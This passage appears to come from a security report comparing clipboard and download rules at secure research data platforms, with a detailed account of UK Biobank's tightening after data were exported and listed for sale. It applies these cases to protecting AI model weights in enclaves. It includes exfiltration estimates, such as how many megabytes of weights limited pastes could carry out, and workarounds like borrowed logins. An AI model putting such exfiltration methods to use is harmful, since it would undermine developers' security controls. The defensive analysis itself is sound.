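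| UCSB | — | — | By the operator, then through a gateway | If the data provider permits it, after a second approval |
| University of Virginia | — | — | Through a transfer server | Through a transfer server |
| Genomics England | — | — | After a review | After a review |
| King's College London | — | — | With permission | After approval |
| Barts Health | — | — | Restricted | Restricted |
| UK Biobank, before April 2026 | — | — | Researchers' own tools | Summary results only |

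Five of the twelve let users paste in and one forbids it. None is known to let users paste out, and four forbid it. Ten have some route for uploads. Nine have a known rule on downloads, and six of those require approval or let only certain staff carry out the download.

These guides hardly mention printing. UCSB comes closest, by offering its desktop to people whose data providers require printing to be disabled. Only UK Biobank has a known procedure for requesting an exception to its download rule, and it stopped taking requests in May 2026. NHS England has a less formal version of this process, in which it questions users after a large paste.

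Most of the operators whose clipboard rules are known let users paste text in but not copy it out. A weight enclave that moved from a closed clipboard to an inward-only one would join the majority of this small group. The sample may overstate that majority, because operators are more likely to explain a feature that works than one that doesn't, and some of the six unknown clipboards may be completely closed.

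UVM has the strictest rules in the table. It blocks the clipboard in both directions and prevents users from copying files to or from their own drives, taking screenshots, or sharing the desktop in a video call. Researchers must either type even a one-line correction by hand or bring it in as a file through the transfer service.

### What happened at UK Biobank

UK Biobank's rules have moved in the opposite direction from CSC's. When it opened to researchers in 2012, they signed a contract to keep the data safe and delete them when the project ended, and they downloaded the data, without names or addresses, to their own computers. UK Biobank launched its online platform in 2021, mainly because the new genome data were too large to send out. Researchers could still download most of the other data.

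In May 2024 it decided to require new projects to use the platform. By the end of August it had marked its files as non-downloadable in every project's workspace, including those of thousands of existing projects.

Researchers outside the UK who worked with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created exemptions. Researchers could apply if software was missing, if computing on the platform cost too much, or if they needed more graphics processors than it could provide. According to UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption*, they had to justify the specific data they wanted and name everyone who would handle them. A committee that met every three months decided on the applications. The exemptions typically ran until the end of 2026, and UK Biobank kept its old instructions for exempt projects online in its *Data access guide*.

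Missing software could easily lead to the same request in a weight enclave. A shortage of graphics processors is less likely to cause it, because the enclave usually has the company's best ones.

The policy's ban on downloading whole-genome data, which applied even to people with an exemption, is worth copying. An AI developer could treat checkpoints the same way, letting managers approve the release of a plot or a script but not of weights. Managers then couldn't be pressured into releasing weights by deadlines or persuasive colleagues.

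The new rule did not affect data that researchers had already downloaded. About 3,000 ongoing projects kept their copies, and around 1,200 of them were still running in April 2026. The last should end by April 2027, nearly three years after the charity changed its policy. About 700 institutions had also failed to confirm that they had deleted data from finished projects. Similarly, if a weight enclave allows outward pasting for a year and then blocks it, the notes researchers pasted out during that year remain outside the enclave.

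The more serious problem was that researchers could take patient data out without an exemption. The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers had to be able to download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained patient data. A researcher could alter a table, save it as her own work and download it.

In April 2026 someone warned UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer data on individual volunteers. The charity believes that in all three cases somebody modified the data on its research platform and then exported them. In two cases, the hospitals involved said that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account, but the charity couldn't verify this independently. It believes nobody bought data through the listings.

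So the exemptions were apparently not how these data got out. But they add to another risk the charity describes, that researchers who publish their analysis code will accidentally include data stored next to it. That mistake is much harder to make when the data never reach the researcher's own computer.

On 23 April UK Biobank closed its platform to everyone. At first it intended to strictly limit the size of exported files and check exports daily for suspicious behaviour, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. It told researchers to expect the platform to reopen in early May.

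The charity then decided to keep the platform closed until it could check what researchers took out. It had estimated that checking everything by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, so it was already planning an automatic system. Researchers wrote in about interrupted analyses, missed conference submissions and thesis deadlines, but the charity didn't bring back exemptions. UK Biobank's *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026) confirmed on 1 July that new requests were closed.

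The plan for reopening is stricter than anything the charity had before. Collins (2026) told users in *UKB-RAP* that they would return in stages from September but couldn't download any results at first. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, and by early 2027 an automatic system should let researchers take out all their results. On 14 September, users were still asking when they could get back in.

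The new rules also include mandatory two-factor login and a 15-minute inactivity limit, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. Before reopening, UK Biobank needed approval from the government bodies that control the health data. On 13 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in stages, with closer checks on researchers and their institutions. It was still uncertain what people could take off the platform, so the University of Manchester put the question on the programme of a users' meeting planned for 16 December (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

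Over 14 years, the charity went from allowing downloads for every approved project, to allowing them only by exemption, to allowing none for a time. An AI company would find it very hard to close its enclave for months while it built an airlock to check outputs, because its own engineers would be locked out of the models they were training. It therefore has more reason than the charity to build the airlock before people start working in the enclave.

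### Which relaxations make theft easier?

The cases fall into four kinds, which have different effects in a weight enclave.

| Kind of relaxation | Example | Effect in a weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule change | CSC lets users paste text in | Small, if nothing can go out the same way |
| Standing exemption for a role | CSC's project manager can export files | Depends on who checks that person's exports |
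| Temporary exception | UK Biobank lets a project download data until a set date | Can be large, because the copies remain after that date |
| Unofficial workaround | Somebody uses a colleague's account | Large, because the records name the wrong person |

Whether the clipboard allows copying into or out of the enclave matters more than how long it stays open. Pasting text in doesn't remove any data. It could bring in a hostile program, but the researcher can already type code and, if the enclave has a package mirror, install packages. A size limit removes much of the remaining danger. At 1,000 characters per paste, a 5-megabyte program encoded as text would take about 6,700 pastes. Even if the whole program got in, the firewall should stop it from sending anything out.

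Allowing inward pasting may even help security, because a ban on pasting code uses up people's limited patience for rules and brings little benefit.

A time limit on pasting out, however, can't protect a page of training notes, because the page fits into a single paste. Even a short exception is risky for weights if each paste can be large. At Horizon's largest clipboard size, the two scripts described earlier might copy out a large part of a model in one afternoon.

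Suppose the exception limits each paste to 1,000 characters, and a script pastes once every second for eight hours. Its 28,800 pastes would carry about 22 megabytes of weights encoded as text, which is about half of the 42-megabyte adapter from the earlier comparison and a tiny fraction of a terabyte. With this limit, an administrator can open the clipboard for an afternoon without much risk to the weights, but the training notes are as exposed as before.

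A standing exemption is safer if somebody else reviews what the exempt person takes out, but it still gives an attacker an obvious target. On an ordinary SD Desktop, a thief who wants to export a file needs the project manager's login, and everyone on the project knows who the manager is. In a weight enclave, people with export rights should need a hardware key for each export as well as for the login.

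Temporary exceptions often outlast their purpose unless they expire automatically. If an administrator opens a researcher's clipboard for a demonstration, neither of them has a reason to revisit the setting the next day, so the enclave's software should close it at a set time. Copies made during the exception remain after it expires, as UK Biobank's deletion problem shows, so a record of what was copied out is as important as the end date.

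Unofficial workarounds are the hardest to count because the people who use them don't ask for permission. A borrowed login is worse than most, since it hides who did the work and bypasses compartmentalisation. Two of the hospitals in the UK Biobank case learned that someone had used a colleague's account only after the charity wrote to them about data for sale.

Working from home is hard to place in the table. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some statistical agencies let researchers connect from home to data they could previously see only in a secure room. An operator can allow this while keeping every clipboard closed, so copying a file becomes no easier, but the rule that keeps phones away from the screen no longer applies. For a short secret, that is a bigger relaxation than any change to inward pasting, and a developer that counted only clipboard exceptions would miss it.

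### AI laboratories

How often AI laboratories relax their restrictions is also unknown. Their public descriptions of their security are too general for an outsider to notice an exception, and Anthropic's excludes some insiders from the threats it covers. Laboratories may have private figures. A developer that followed the clipboard rule from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have to authorise and monitor every exception, so it could easily calculate its own rate.

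The health and university environments are a poor guide to what that rate would be, because most of them hold data that belong to somebody else. UCSB can't allow an export unless the data provider permits it, and UK Biobank closed its platform at the government's request. An AI company owns its weights, so it can loosen a rule the same day a researcher complains, without asking anyone outside the company.

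An AI company's engineers may press for exceptions, though chat and editing tools inside the enclave would reduce the need for them. The rate of exceptions probably varies between companies, and perhaps between a quiet month and the week before a model's release.
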